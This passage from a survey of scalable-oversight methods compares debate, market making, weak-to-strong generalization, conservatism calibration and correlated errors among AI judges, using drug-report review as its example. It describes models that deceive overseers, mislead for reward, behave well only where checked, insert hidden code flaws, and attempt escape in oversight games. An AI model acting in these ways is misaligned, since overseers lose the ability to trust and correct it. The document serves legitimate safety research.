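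The models usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on science, general knowledge and school mathematics. For instance, high school examples helped a model with college questions almost as much as college examples did. Easy examples sometimes worked better than hard ones because they cost less to collect and contained fewer mistakes. Hase and colleagues suggest that examples of any difficulty bring out skills the model already has. If so, developers could use the settled drug reports to show a model what kind of verdict they want, but not to teach it new toxicology.

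Also in 2024, Sun and colleagues trained models to evaluate solutions to easy mathematics problems and used them to judge solutions to harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results as showing that models that learned to answer easy problems did not necessarily do well on harder ones, but models that learned to evaluate answers could. This is encouraging for the drug case, where developers need a model to evaluate answers rather than write them.

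Kordi and colleagues' own results are much less encouraging. They measured difficulty using the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, with a formula that examiners use for school tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one two points above it has an 88% chance. Each set of questions was divided into ten levels of difficulty, and models were trained on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on levels further away. On distant levels, the models sometimes did worse than with no training.

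The two studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these barely correlate with how difficult questions are for models. A set of questions that are easy for people therefore contains many that are hard for models, which may be why training on it works so well.

The human measure of difficulty matters more for oversight because it determines which labels people can trust. But the good results may depend on the mismatch between what people and models find hard. If the hardest drug reports are hard for both, the settled ones may be too different from them to help. Burns and colleagues saw a hint of this in chess. Models trained on puzzles that people find easy improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly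 worse.

The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), plain fine-tuning on easy planning-type problems was the only method that didn't help with harder versions, and reinforcement learning helped most. However, when the same procedure appeared in a different form, transfer was close to zero or negative unless the models had special two-stage training. A model that has learned from drug reports in one format might therefore handle another format poorly.

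More settled reports would solve only part of the problem. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The first, which comes from having a limited sample, grows roughly in proportion to

√(change to the model / number of examples)

The second source of error comes from the difference between the training cases and the cases of interest. If training changes the model by the same amount in both cases, using 4,000 settled reports instead of 1,000 halves the first source of error but doesn't reduce the second. Training on harder examples reduces the second, but the model may have to change more to fit them, which increases the first.

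### Labels that agree with each other

Developers can also try to do without outside labels. Jiaxin Wen and other colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). An algorithm searches for a set of labels that fit together, using a score of the form

score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

To calculate the first part, the algorithm measures how much probability the model gives to an example's label when shown all the other labelled examples. The second part counts logical conflicts, such as two reports that reach opposite conclusions about the same drug but are both labelled "right". Without this part, the algorithm could label every report "right", which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

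The search starts from a few random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck. The developers then train the model on the resulting labels.

If the model already represents the difference between sound and misleading reports, sorting them that way should make each label easy to predict from the others. On questions about mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, the method did about as well as training on correct labels. It failed to produce an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing made that pattern stand out to the model. People also tuned a version of this method and three others for the automated-research experiment, where none of the four scored above 0.23 on chat preferences. The models in that experiment were small, so they may have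 had less knowledge to bring out.

The developers also can't use consistency to determine which pattern they have found. Both "this report is right" and "regulators approved this drug" sort drug reports consistently. To distinguish them, the developers would need at least a few trusted labels from cases where the regulators were wrong.

### Guidance that people can read

With the methods so far, the rule that a model learns stays inside its network, where developers can't easily inspect it. Paul Christiano's essay *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed having an AI write the rule down, an approach now known as *imitative generalization*. The AI searches for guidance z that makes this score as high as possible:

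score(z) = plausibility of z × chance that people using z give all the known verdicts

Before seeing the data, people judge how plausible the guidance is. They, or a model that imitates them, then use the selected guidance to judge new cases.

Suppose there are 20 settled drug reports, and the misleading ones happen to be longer. One candidate for z is "distrust long reports". People give it a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a good rule, but with its help they would put 90% on the correct verdict each time. Another is "distrust reports that can't account for every patient". People give this a 1 in 10 chance, and it leads them to put 80% on each correct verdict. The scores are

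0.0001 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.000012 for length

0.1 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0012 for missing patients

so the sensible rule wins by a factor of nearly 100. An ordinary model might have picked length because it fits the verdicts better. If the pattern continued, length would overtake missing patients after about 60 reports, but people could at least read the rule and ask why length mattered.

The main attraction is that people decide how the lessons of old reports apply to new ones. People with the guidance can judge a sample of new reports, so developers can train and test the imitating model on the kind of report it will face. But the guidance has to contain everything relevant that the AI has learned. For toxicology this might fill a library, and people would need decomposition or debate to assess it. The guidance would also omit knowledge that nobody can put into words, like a toxicologist's intuition. The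 proposal remains mostly theoretical.

### Truth or the reviewer's opinion?

All of these methods except imitative generalization depend on the model naturally learning the intended rule. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the assumptions behind their plans. They also assume that, before this training, the model has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its developers.

Training may instead favour the rule of predicting what the overseer would say. Suppose regilators reached the wrong conclusion about 30 of the 1,000 old drug reports. The rule "say whether the report is right" matches 970 of the labels, while "say what regulators concluded" matches all 1,000. Removing the 30 mistakes would leave both rules matching every label, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

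Settled reports help catch a model that only predicts what the original reviewer would have said. Some approved drugs turned out years later to be dangerous, and labels based on the later evidence penalise the model for approving them. But these labels can't penalise a model that predicts what regulators will eventually discover. Such a model would approve a harmful drug if nobody would ever trace the harm back to it.

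Burns and colleagues tested how much damage imitation could do by adding the teacher's label to every question, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. At the other extreme, they made the label errors completely random while keeping the number of wrong labels the same, and the student was then far more accurate than the labels it had learned from.

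Human mistakes lie between these extremes, and are probably closer to the first than a small model's mistakes are, because language models are trained extensively to predict what people write. Larger students might therefore copy more of a human teacher's mistakes than smaller students do.

A model could also behave well only where the overseer can check. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which strong models satisfied a weak supervisor on questions the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others. Good results on the settled drug reports would not reveal this, because developers know the answers for those reports.

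### Have the models already read the answers?

The other main objection is that the experiments make generalization look easier than it will be. GPT-4's training text included people's answers to many similar questions, so the teacher's labels may only have elicited answers that were in that text. Burns and colleagues found that the largest models could often do nearly as well with five examples in the prompt as after full training, which suggests that this knowledge was already easy to elicit. Insights beyond what people know wouldn't appear in the training text and could be much harder to elicit.

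Burns and colleagues tested this with image recognition. Their students had learned from pictures without category labels. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that named 56.6% of the test pictures correctly.

| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap to the teacher | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger gap to the teacher | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

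Both students clearly beat their teacher, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a model to have seen people doing the task. The stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap, though two students are too few to show a trend. The categories were also ones people recognise at a glance, such as animals and household objects. The objection is strongest for concepts people have not yet formed, such as a type of drug damage that no doctor has identified.

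Drug reports would allow a stricter test. Developers could take drugs whose safety verdict changed after a model's training text was collected, train the model on older settled cases, and see whether it predicts the change. The training text couldn't contain the new verdicts, but it might contain the early case reports that led doctors to them, so developers would have to search it for those reports.

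## Do five families cover every proposal?

Most proposals are easy to classify by the assumption they cannot work without, but some use a technique from one family and depend on the assumption of another.

Classifications differ most on recursive reward modelling. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) lists it under task decomposition, next to iterated amplification. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a city plan, where one agent helps to evaluate the traffic system and others help with road widths and public transport. That example is clearly decomposition, but an assistant can also help without taking over part of the job, for example by finding a footnote on page 140 of a report. The reviewer still grades the whole report, so the scheme fails if the assistants share the reviewer's blind spots, even if they split the work well. Recursive reward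 modelling therefore belongs under AI assistance, and also needs decomposition when the assistants divide the work.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, showed how similar recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification can be in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). Suppose the reviewer works out an answer with the current model's help, then rates the new agent by how close it comes to that answer. An agent gets the highest rating by giving exactly the assisted reviewer's answer, which is what iterated amplification trains a model to do. Recursive reward modelling allows reviewers to rate this way but doesn't require it.

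Prover-verifier games are a checkability constraint because they fail if no way of writing right solutions lets a weaker reader tell them from wrong ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) groups them with debate because a sneaky prover competes with a helpful one. However, the developers already know which solutions are wrong and train the verifier on that knowledge, so the method doesn't depend on the truthful side winning an argument.

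Process supervision is harder to place. As in decomposition, the overseer judges small steps and assumes that good steps add up to a good result. But in decomposition, the reviewer's team splits up the task by asking its own questions about the drug report, which it can do even if the report's author hid its reasoning. In process supervision, the overseer has only the steps the author chose to write down, so the method fails when those steps leave out the real work. This is a reason to put it under checkability, but someone more worried about sound steps adding up to a bad plan could reasonably put it under decomposition.

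Debate with a single critique is nearly the same as AI assistance, and the critic's reward usually determines which family a method belongs to. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for winning the judge's votes, so their experiment tests adversarial argument. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) makes a similar distinction, noting that critique need not be zero-sum and that a judge may reject both sides. Elasky and colleagues did no training, and their critic was free to agree with the solution, so although their paper is about debate, their results are better evidence for AI assistance than for the claim that truth wins under competition.

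### Predicting where the judge will end up

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) trains two models. The *predictor* estimates the probability that the reviewer will accept the drug report after hearing all the arguments. The *trader* then writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible, in either direction. The predictor makes a new estimate, the trader argues again, and they continue until the estimates settle or the rounds run out. The reviewer then reads the arguments and gives a final probability. Training penalises every estimate that missed this final probability, and it pays the trader

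reward for one round = |new estimate − old estimate|

Suppose the predictor's first estimate is 80%. The trader points out that 300 patients are missing, and the estimate drops to 30%, which earns the trader 50 points. The trader then quotes the footnote, and the estimate drops to 5%, which earns 25 more. The reviewer reads both arguments and also settles on 5%. Because training penalises the early estimates too, the predictor gradually learns to give such reports a low probability before the trader argues. Nothing the trader could say would then change the estimate. Developers discard the trader and ask the predictor questions.

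The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share pays $1 if the reviewer rejects the report and currently costs 20 cents. Someone who knew about the footnote could buy the share and then reveal the footnote, raising the share's price to 95 cents. If nobody can make money this way, the price already reflects every argument anyone could still make.

The trader has to be short-sighted, caring only about the current round. Hubinger worries that a trader that planned ahead would release its information in small pieces to keep earning rewards. It might also mislead first and correct itself later. If it could push the estimate from 80% up to 95% and then down to 5%, it would earn 15 + 90 = 105 points, instead of 75 for moving it straight to 5%. The predictor has to be short-sighted too, or it might influence the reviewer to make its own predictions come true. Hubinger thinks this condition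 is easier to check than the one debate needs. In market making, any sign of planning across rounds is a warning, whereas debaters have to plan within a debate but not beyond it.

The trader can also lie. To counter this, Hubinger proposes *cross-examination*, in which the trader may question a saved copy of itself from an earlier round. Exposing an earlier lie changes the estimate a lot, which earns the trader a large reward. If lies are always exposed, they never affect the final answer, and the predictor learns to ignore them.

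Market making belongs with adversarial argument. Bowman and colleagues call it a "derivative of debate", and both methods depend on the reviewer believing the truth after hearing everything. If a false argument would permanently convince the reviewer, an accurate predictor will report the false belief. The main difference is that debate tests the two positions its debaters chose, while a single trader can argue for any position that might still change the reviewer's mind.

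One version also depends on decomposition. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal imagined a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. With 1,024 numbers, debaters can halve the list ten times and let the judge check one addition. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe the trader's claim about half the list, so the trader would have to write out all 1,023 additions.

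Hubinger proposes letting the trader cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. If the predictor gives 300 for one half of the list and 250 for the other, the judge only has to check that the total is 550. The predictor learns the sums of short lists first, then uses them to learn the sums of longer ones. But this works only if every question can be broken down into simpler ones, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a question about drug safety. Otherwise two mistakes can support each other, as when the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8 justifies its answer that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa.

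There is little evidence about how market making works in practice. In October 2025, Jain and colleagues listed it among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks, along with iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. A month later, *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) described an implementation in which language models act as traders and move a shared probability by presenting new evidence.

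### Making the agent more cautious

Overman and Bayati's own method, published in May 2026, fits none of the five families. It applies to an AI agent that takes many actions in a row and always has a safe fallback, such as referring a decision to a person. The agent gives each possible action a utility. Several weaker overseers then score every action, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from the scores they gave the fallback. It chooses the action with the highest

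utility − λ × total difference from the fallback

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose an agent can approve a drug, with a utility of 0.9, or refer it to a committee, with a utility of 0.3, and the overseers' scores for the two options differ by 2 in total. With λ = 0.2, approval scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the agent approves. With λ = 0.4, approval scores 0.1 and the agent refers the drug to the committee.

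After each action, someone reports how much harm it did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ changes:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the developers will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one, so the long-run rate of harm is no more than 1 in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that this limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The average rate can exceed α early on, but the maximum excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of actions.

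The test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. For the most thorough solution, it had a 50% chance of being secretly instructed to insert a security flaw. The quickest solution served as the fallback. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution alongside four randomly chosen files from the project.

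| Choice of solution | Flawed code deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm stayed close to the target or below it, but the overseers contributed little. Someone who ignored them and picked the thorough solution for a random 9% of problems and the quickest for the rest would also deploy flawed code about 5% of the time and solve about 13.5% of the problems. The overseers' scores therefore raised the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point, or about two problems out of 300. The overseers may have been more useful in a text adventure game with moral choices, where a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. However, Overman and Bayati point out that good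 behavior was often rewarded in that game anyway.

The proof also holds for poor overseers, as long as they score each action at least slightly differently from the fallback, because λ can then rise until the agent always chooses the fallback. Poor overseers make the agent refer more decisions, including harmless ones. The method thus limits what must be overseen without changing the overseer's judgement.

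It also assumes that somebody later finds out whether an action did harm. Overman and Bayati allow for random errors and bounded delays in this feedback, but acknowledge that reliable verdicts are often rare and that a long-run average gives little protection against a single catastrophe. For the drug report, finding out whether approval did harm could take years, and it is most of what the reviewer wanted help with.

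*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* also falls outside the five families. The AI has the same goal as a person but doesn't know what that goal is, so it has to infer it from what the person does. A report-writing AI of this kind would have less reason to mislead the reviewer, because a misled reviewer's choices reveal less about what the reviewer wants. Ji and colleagues include this under scalable oversight but note that it tries to remove the incentive to game oversight instead of strengthening the overseer. The method needs an accurate model of how people behave and training that gives the AI this goal.

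### Other ways to divide the field

Most surveys divide scalable oversight by technique. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) has three groups: decomposition, AI-generated feedback and debate. Ji and colleagues have five: reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, debate, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They discuss weak-to-strong generalization separately, as an option when evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it. Their survey shows that amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all rely on evaluation being easier than production, and that all three risk accumulating errors.

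Google DeepMind uses a broader label, *amplified oversight*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as reducing hard questions to ones that people can supervise, with debate as the main example. Jain and colleagues also apply the label to amplification, recursive reward modelling and market making. The broad label suits a developer who wants a better training signal from any source, but it is less useful for predicting how the signal will go wrong.

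Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) evaluates every proposal on the same four criteria. *Outer alignment* is whether training rewards the behaviour people want, and *inner alignment* is whether the trained model actually pursues what training rewards. *Training competitiveness* is whether developers could afford the method when rivals use cheaper ones, and *performance competitiveness* is whether the resulting system could do the jobs people want from advanced AI. Market making, for example, produces a system that answers questions, which might satisfy a chief executive but not someone who needs a robot. The five families mostly concern outer alignment, so two proposals in the same family can differ greatly on the other three criteria.

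Hubinger also ordered proposals by the hardest problems they could solve in principle, extending the argument by which Irving and colleagues connected debate with PSPACE. A proposal *accesses* a class of problems if a person limited to polynomial time has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer all of those problems correctly. The person needn't be able to check the answers. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) gives the corrected order. (HCH is an imagined tree of people who each consult further copies of the tree.)

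| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those a computer can solve in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Those it can solve with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Those it can solve in exponential time | Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Those whose solutions it can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
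| R | All yes-or-no problems that some program always answers correctly | Amplification and market making with pointers |

*Pointers* let people pass on references to texts too long to read. Small rule changes can affect a proposal's place in the ordering more than the choice of family does. Cross-examination moves debate past recursive reward modelling, and pointers move market making from EXP to R. The places in the ordering are only lower bounds, so a proposal may be more powerful than its place suggests.

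Like the original debate theorem, the ordering assumes optimal play, and one commenter warned that safety arguments about optimal models may not carry over to models anyone could build. Complexity classes also describe human abilities poorly. As another commenter noted, a person can solve a small logic puzzle from a class of problems that are very hard at large sizes, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

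Some researchers see oversight as a matter of degree. They think people could eventually understand most individual actions of near-future AI systems, but the systems will take far too many actions for people to check them all. The drug reviewer, for example, could probably check a report given a year with the trial records. On this view, the important measure of a method is how accurate its verdicts are for a given amount of human time. An agency with 200 reviewer-days could spend one day on each of 200 reports or 50 days on each of four. If future models learn well from a few examples, four excellent verdicts might train them better than 200 hasty ones. The distinction between "too expensive to check" and "impossible to check" disappears only for actions so subtle that checking one would use up the whole project's budget.

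| Classification | What it divides by | How it treats the five families |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Technique | Separates AI feedback from recursive reward modelling, has no heading for checkability, and adds cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Whether the method makes hard questions supervisable | Brings decomposition, adversarial argument and assistance under one label |
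| *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* | Two kinds of alignment and two of competitiveness | Compares individual proposals, including those within a family |
| *Weak HCH accesses EXP* | Hardest problems solvable with optimal models | Puts methods from three families in one class and splits debate between two |
| Oversight as a matter of degree | Accuracy for a given amount of human time | Compares all the families on one scale |

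### Training or deployment?

Sorting methods by mechanism helps most with working out why a method might fail and which experiments are relevant to it. It helps much less with deciding when to use the method. For example, developers can run the same debate procedure thousands of times to train a report-writing AI, or once to decide whether to accept a finished report.

Judge hacking is a danger during training, but a deployed system that no longer learns can't learn to exploit its judge. A single wrong verdict after deployment could still put a dangerous drug on the market. Deployment may also limit how long oversight can take. A critic that needs an hour could work well for training the AI that writes drug reports, but an agent that adjusts doses on a hospital ward can't wait an hour before every change.

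## How do the families compare, and do they fail together?

Existing experiments don't show which of the five families works best, because researchers measured different things on different tasks and the results can't be converted to a common scale. Wu and colleagues had readers rate book summaries from 1 to 7, McAleese and colleagues counted the bugs that a critic found, and Burns and colleagues calculated how much of a performance gap a student model closed.

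The judges also had different handicaps. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes three: a judge may have less information than the AI, be a weaker model, or lack a tool such as a calculator. The debate experiments suggested that a method can work well for a judge with one handicap and do little for a judge with another. Elasky and colleagues found that results were hard to compare even within debate, because protocols, tasks and judges differed.

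Judge accuracy is also a poor common measure, because it can be high even when the judge provides no oversight. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics questions, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore score over 90%.

They propose measuring how much an AI gains by telling the truth:

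score difference = log(belief in the true answer) − log(belief in the false answer)

The judge's belief in an answer is the probability it gives that answer after hearing the AI argue for it. If the judge gives a true answer 80% and a false one 60%, the difference between the natural logarithms of these beliefs is 0.29, so the AI does better by arguing for the true answer even though the judge is too easily persuaded. In a small trial with 100 questions and one judge model, debate gave honesty the largest advantage, while consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than simply asking the judge for an answer.

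This measure suits methods in which an AI argues for something. It would not capture the main benefit of weak-to-strong generalization, because it would score only the teacher's labels and not the student's improvement on them.

A fair comparison of the families would use the same drug reports, AI author and reviewers, and give each method equal human time and computation. Otherwise, a team answering 100 subquestions should beat one tired reviewer even if decomposition itself doesn't help. Judges can become less reliable during training, so the developers would also train the author against each method for the same length of time, then compare the finished reports with verdicts they had kept hidden.

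### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, held more of this fixed than most. They had up to 14 language models play both sides of four games, in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker from getting past it. They then gave every model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

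An overseer with an equal rating wins 50% of the time, one 200 points behind wins 24%, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

To see how oversight changes as models improve, Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it could play at all, rise steadily with general ability, and flatten again once it played perfectly. A simple counting game showed all three stages. In the oversight games, whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve depends on which side's rating rises faster.

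They also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success are multiplied together. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable attacker, and both ratings rise one for one with general ability. If the attacker is 800 points more capable, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so all four succeed with probability 0.76⁴ ≈ 33%. With eight steps, the probability falls to 27% because there are more chances to fail.

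Nesting doesn't help when the game doesn't favour the overseer. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 1% of the time and two steps succeed slightly less often.

The last column of this table shows the predicted success of nested oversight with the best number of steps for each game, when the final attacker is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer does | As models improve | Predicted success |
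|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters' ratings stay flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a flaw hidden in a program | Attackers improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to prevent an AI's escape in a simulated story | Overseers improve, attackers stay roughly flat | 9.4% |

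The prediction for debate is less than two points better than a coin toss. Debate appears to do best by far because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games.

The percentages also depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer in the experiment faced an attacker 400 points more capable. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers, which makes the 10% look like a product of the extrapolation. Stronger models scored higher there because they more often wrote a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working flaw.

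The general finding that success usually falls as the gap grows seems more reliable than any of the four numbers. Engels and colleagues add that oversight has to keep working. If every new generation of AI requires another round of oversight and any failure is permanent, a 99% success rate per round leaves about a 50% chance of getting through 69 rounds without a failure.

These games do not compare the five families with one another. Debate represents adversarial argument, and Backdoor Code resembles review by an AI judge. Mafia and Wargames test whether models can detect or contain a hostile agent. None of the games decomposes a question or requires checkable work. Engels and colleagues also leave out weak-to-strong generalization because their games involve no training.

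### Two checks with the same blind spot

Multiplying the chances for each step assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Developers make the same assumption when they expect a second check to catch what the first one missed. If each check misses a share p of flawed reports and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of flawed reports. If their misses are independent, 1% of flawed reports get past both. If they always miss the same reports, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, more than five times as many as a developer who assumed independence would expect.

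A mediocre second check that makes different mistakes from the first can be more useful than a good one that makes the same mistakes. If the first check misses 10% of flawed reports and the second independently misses 20%, only 2% get past both.

Training can make a shared blind spot worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that optimising work for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose training against the first check eventually leaves only flaws that this check misses. A second check with independent errors would still catch 90% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only 45%, because it misses

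p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%

This assumes that the remaining flaws are typical of those the first check misses.

Correlation can also mislead an overseer even when every individual finding is sound. Ten analyses in the drug report might each correctly state that the drug looks safe in the available data, but if all ten use the same incomplete patient register, they give much less evidence than ten separate trials. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling yet has a good method for combining such evidence. AI researchers that share weights, data and training could make the problem harder, since a large body of their work may contain many hidden connections.

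### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Software engineers have also studied this problem, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two of their experiments. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a more recent experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

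To measure how alike two models are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. This is the same as the two checks with a correlation of 0.5. For questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

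Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove favouritism.

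Students also gained less from a teacher's labels when the two had made similar mistakes before training. Across 12 teacher-student pairs, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. A student can apparently learn things from a weaker teacher that it would not have known otherwise. Training on the teacher's labels led the student to the right answer on 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but the student got wrong even after training on the correct answers.

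The most worrying result is that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with different measures and over 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

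Studies from 2026 show what this does to a panel of AI judges. A panel of n judges carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right over 99.9% of the time.

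Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. That ambiguity matters less in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), where judges chose between a better and a worse answer. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did.

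Wrong labels could explain part of this, though probably not all of it. If 2% of the labels were wrong, they would account for about a quarter of the apparent errors of a judge that seemed 92% accurate, and every judge that answered those items correctly would be marked wrong on them. The same problem could exaggerate the trend towards more similar mistakes among better models. The 0.56 figure is therefore only a rough measure of shared blind spots.

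Judges of very different ability overlapped much less, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and made its majority vote slightly more accurate. But a panel of just the three best judges still did better on that test, because the small judges' independence didn't make up for their many wrong votes.

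Using a different kind of AI may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that the two made many of the same mistakes. Unclear grading conventions and disagreement among the human graders could partly explain the overlap, in which case a better model wouldn't help.

Some reported error correlations are weak evidence of shared blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. But two forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens, even if 70% was the best possible forecast.

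A low average correlation between judges doesn't prove that a panel is safe, either. Hossain and colleagues took examples where a group of biased judges favoured the answer labelled correct, then reversed the labels so that this answer was marked wrong. On the altered data, the judges' votes looked less correlated and the panel appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent judges, up from 3.4, but its majority verdicts became less reliable. Developers need to know which judges fail together and on what, as well as how often.

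### Which conditions break which families?

All this evidence is about models doing the same job, so it doesn't show whether methods such as debate and weak-to-strong generalization would miss the same flaw in a drug report. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) approaches that question by reasoning about what could make each technique fail. It considers seven techniques and seven conditions, including collusion between AIs and sudden jumps in capability.

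RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are vulnerable to the same six conditions. Debate is vulnerable to five of them, but it might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. This exception is weaker than it looks because it relies on theorems in which honest debaters win. The table lists fewer weaknesses for iterated amplification than for the other three, but it marks the method as unaffected by deception and collusion, which could affect it according to the text. All four methods share one vulnerability, a model that behaves well in training but generalizes badly afterwards.

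Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Counting shared weaknesses doesn't measure correlation, because two methods that share one likely weakness will fail together more often than two that share five very unlikely ones. The table below applies the same approach to the five families. Its entries are judgements based on how the methods work and on the experiments so far.

| Condition | Decomposition | Adversarial argument | AI assistance | Checkability constraints | Generalization |
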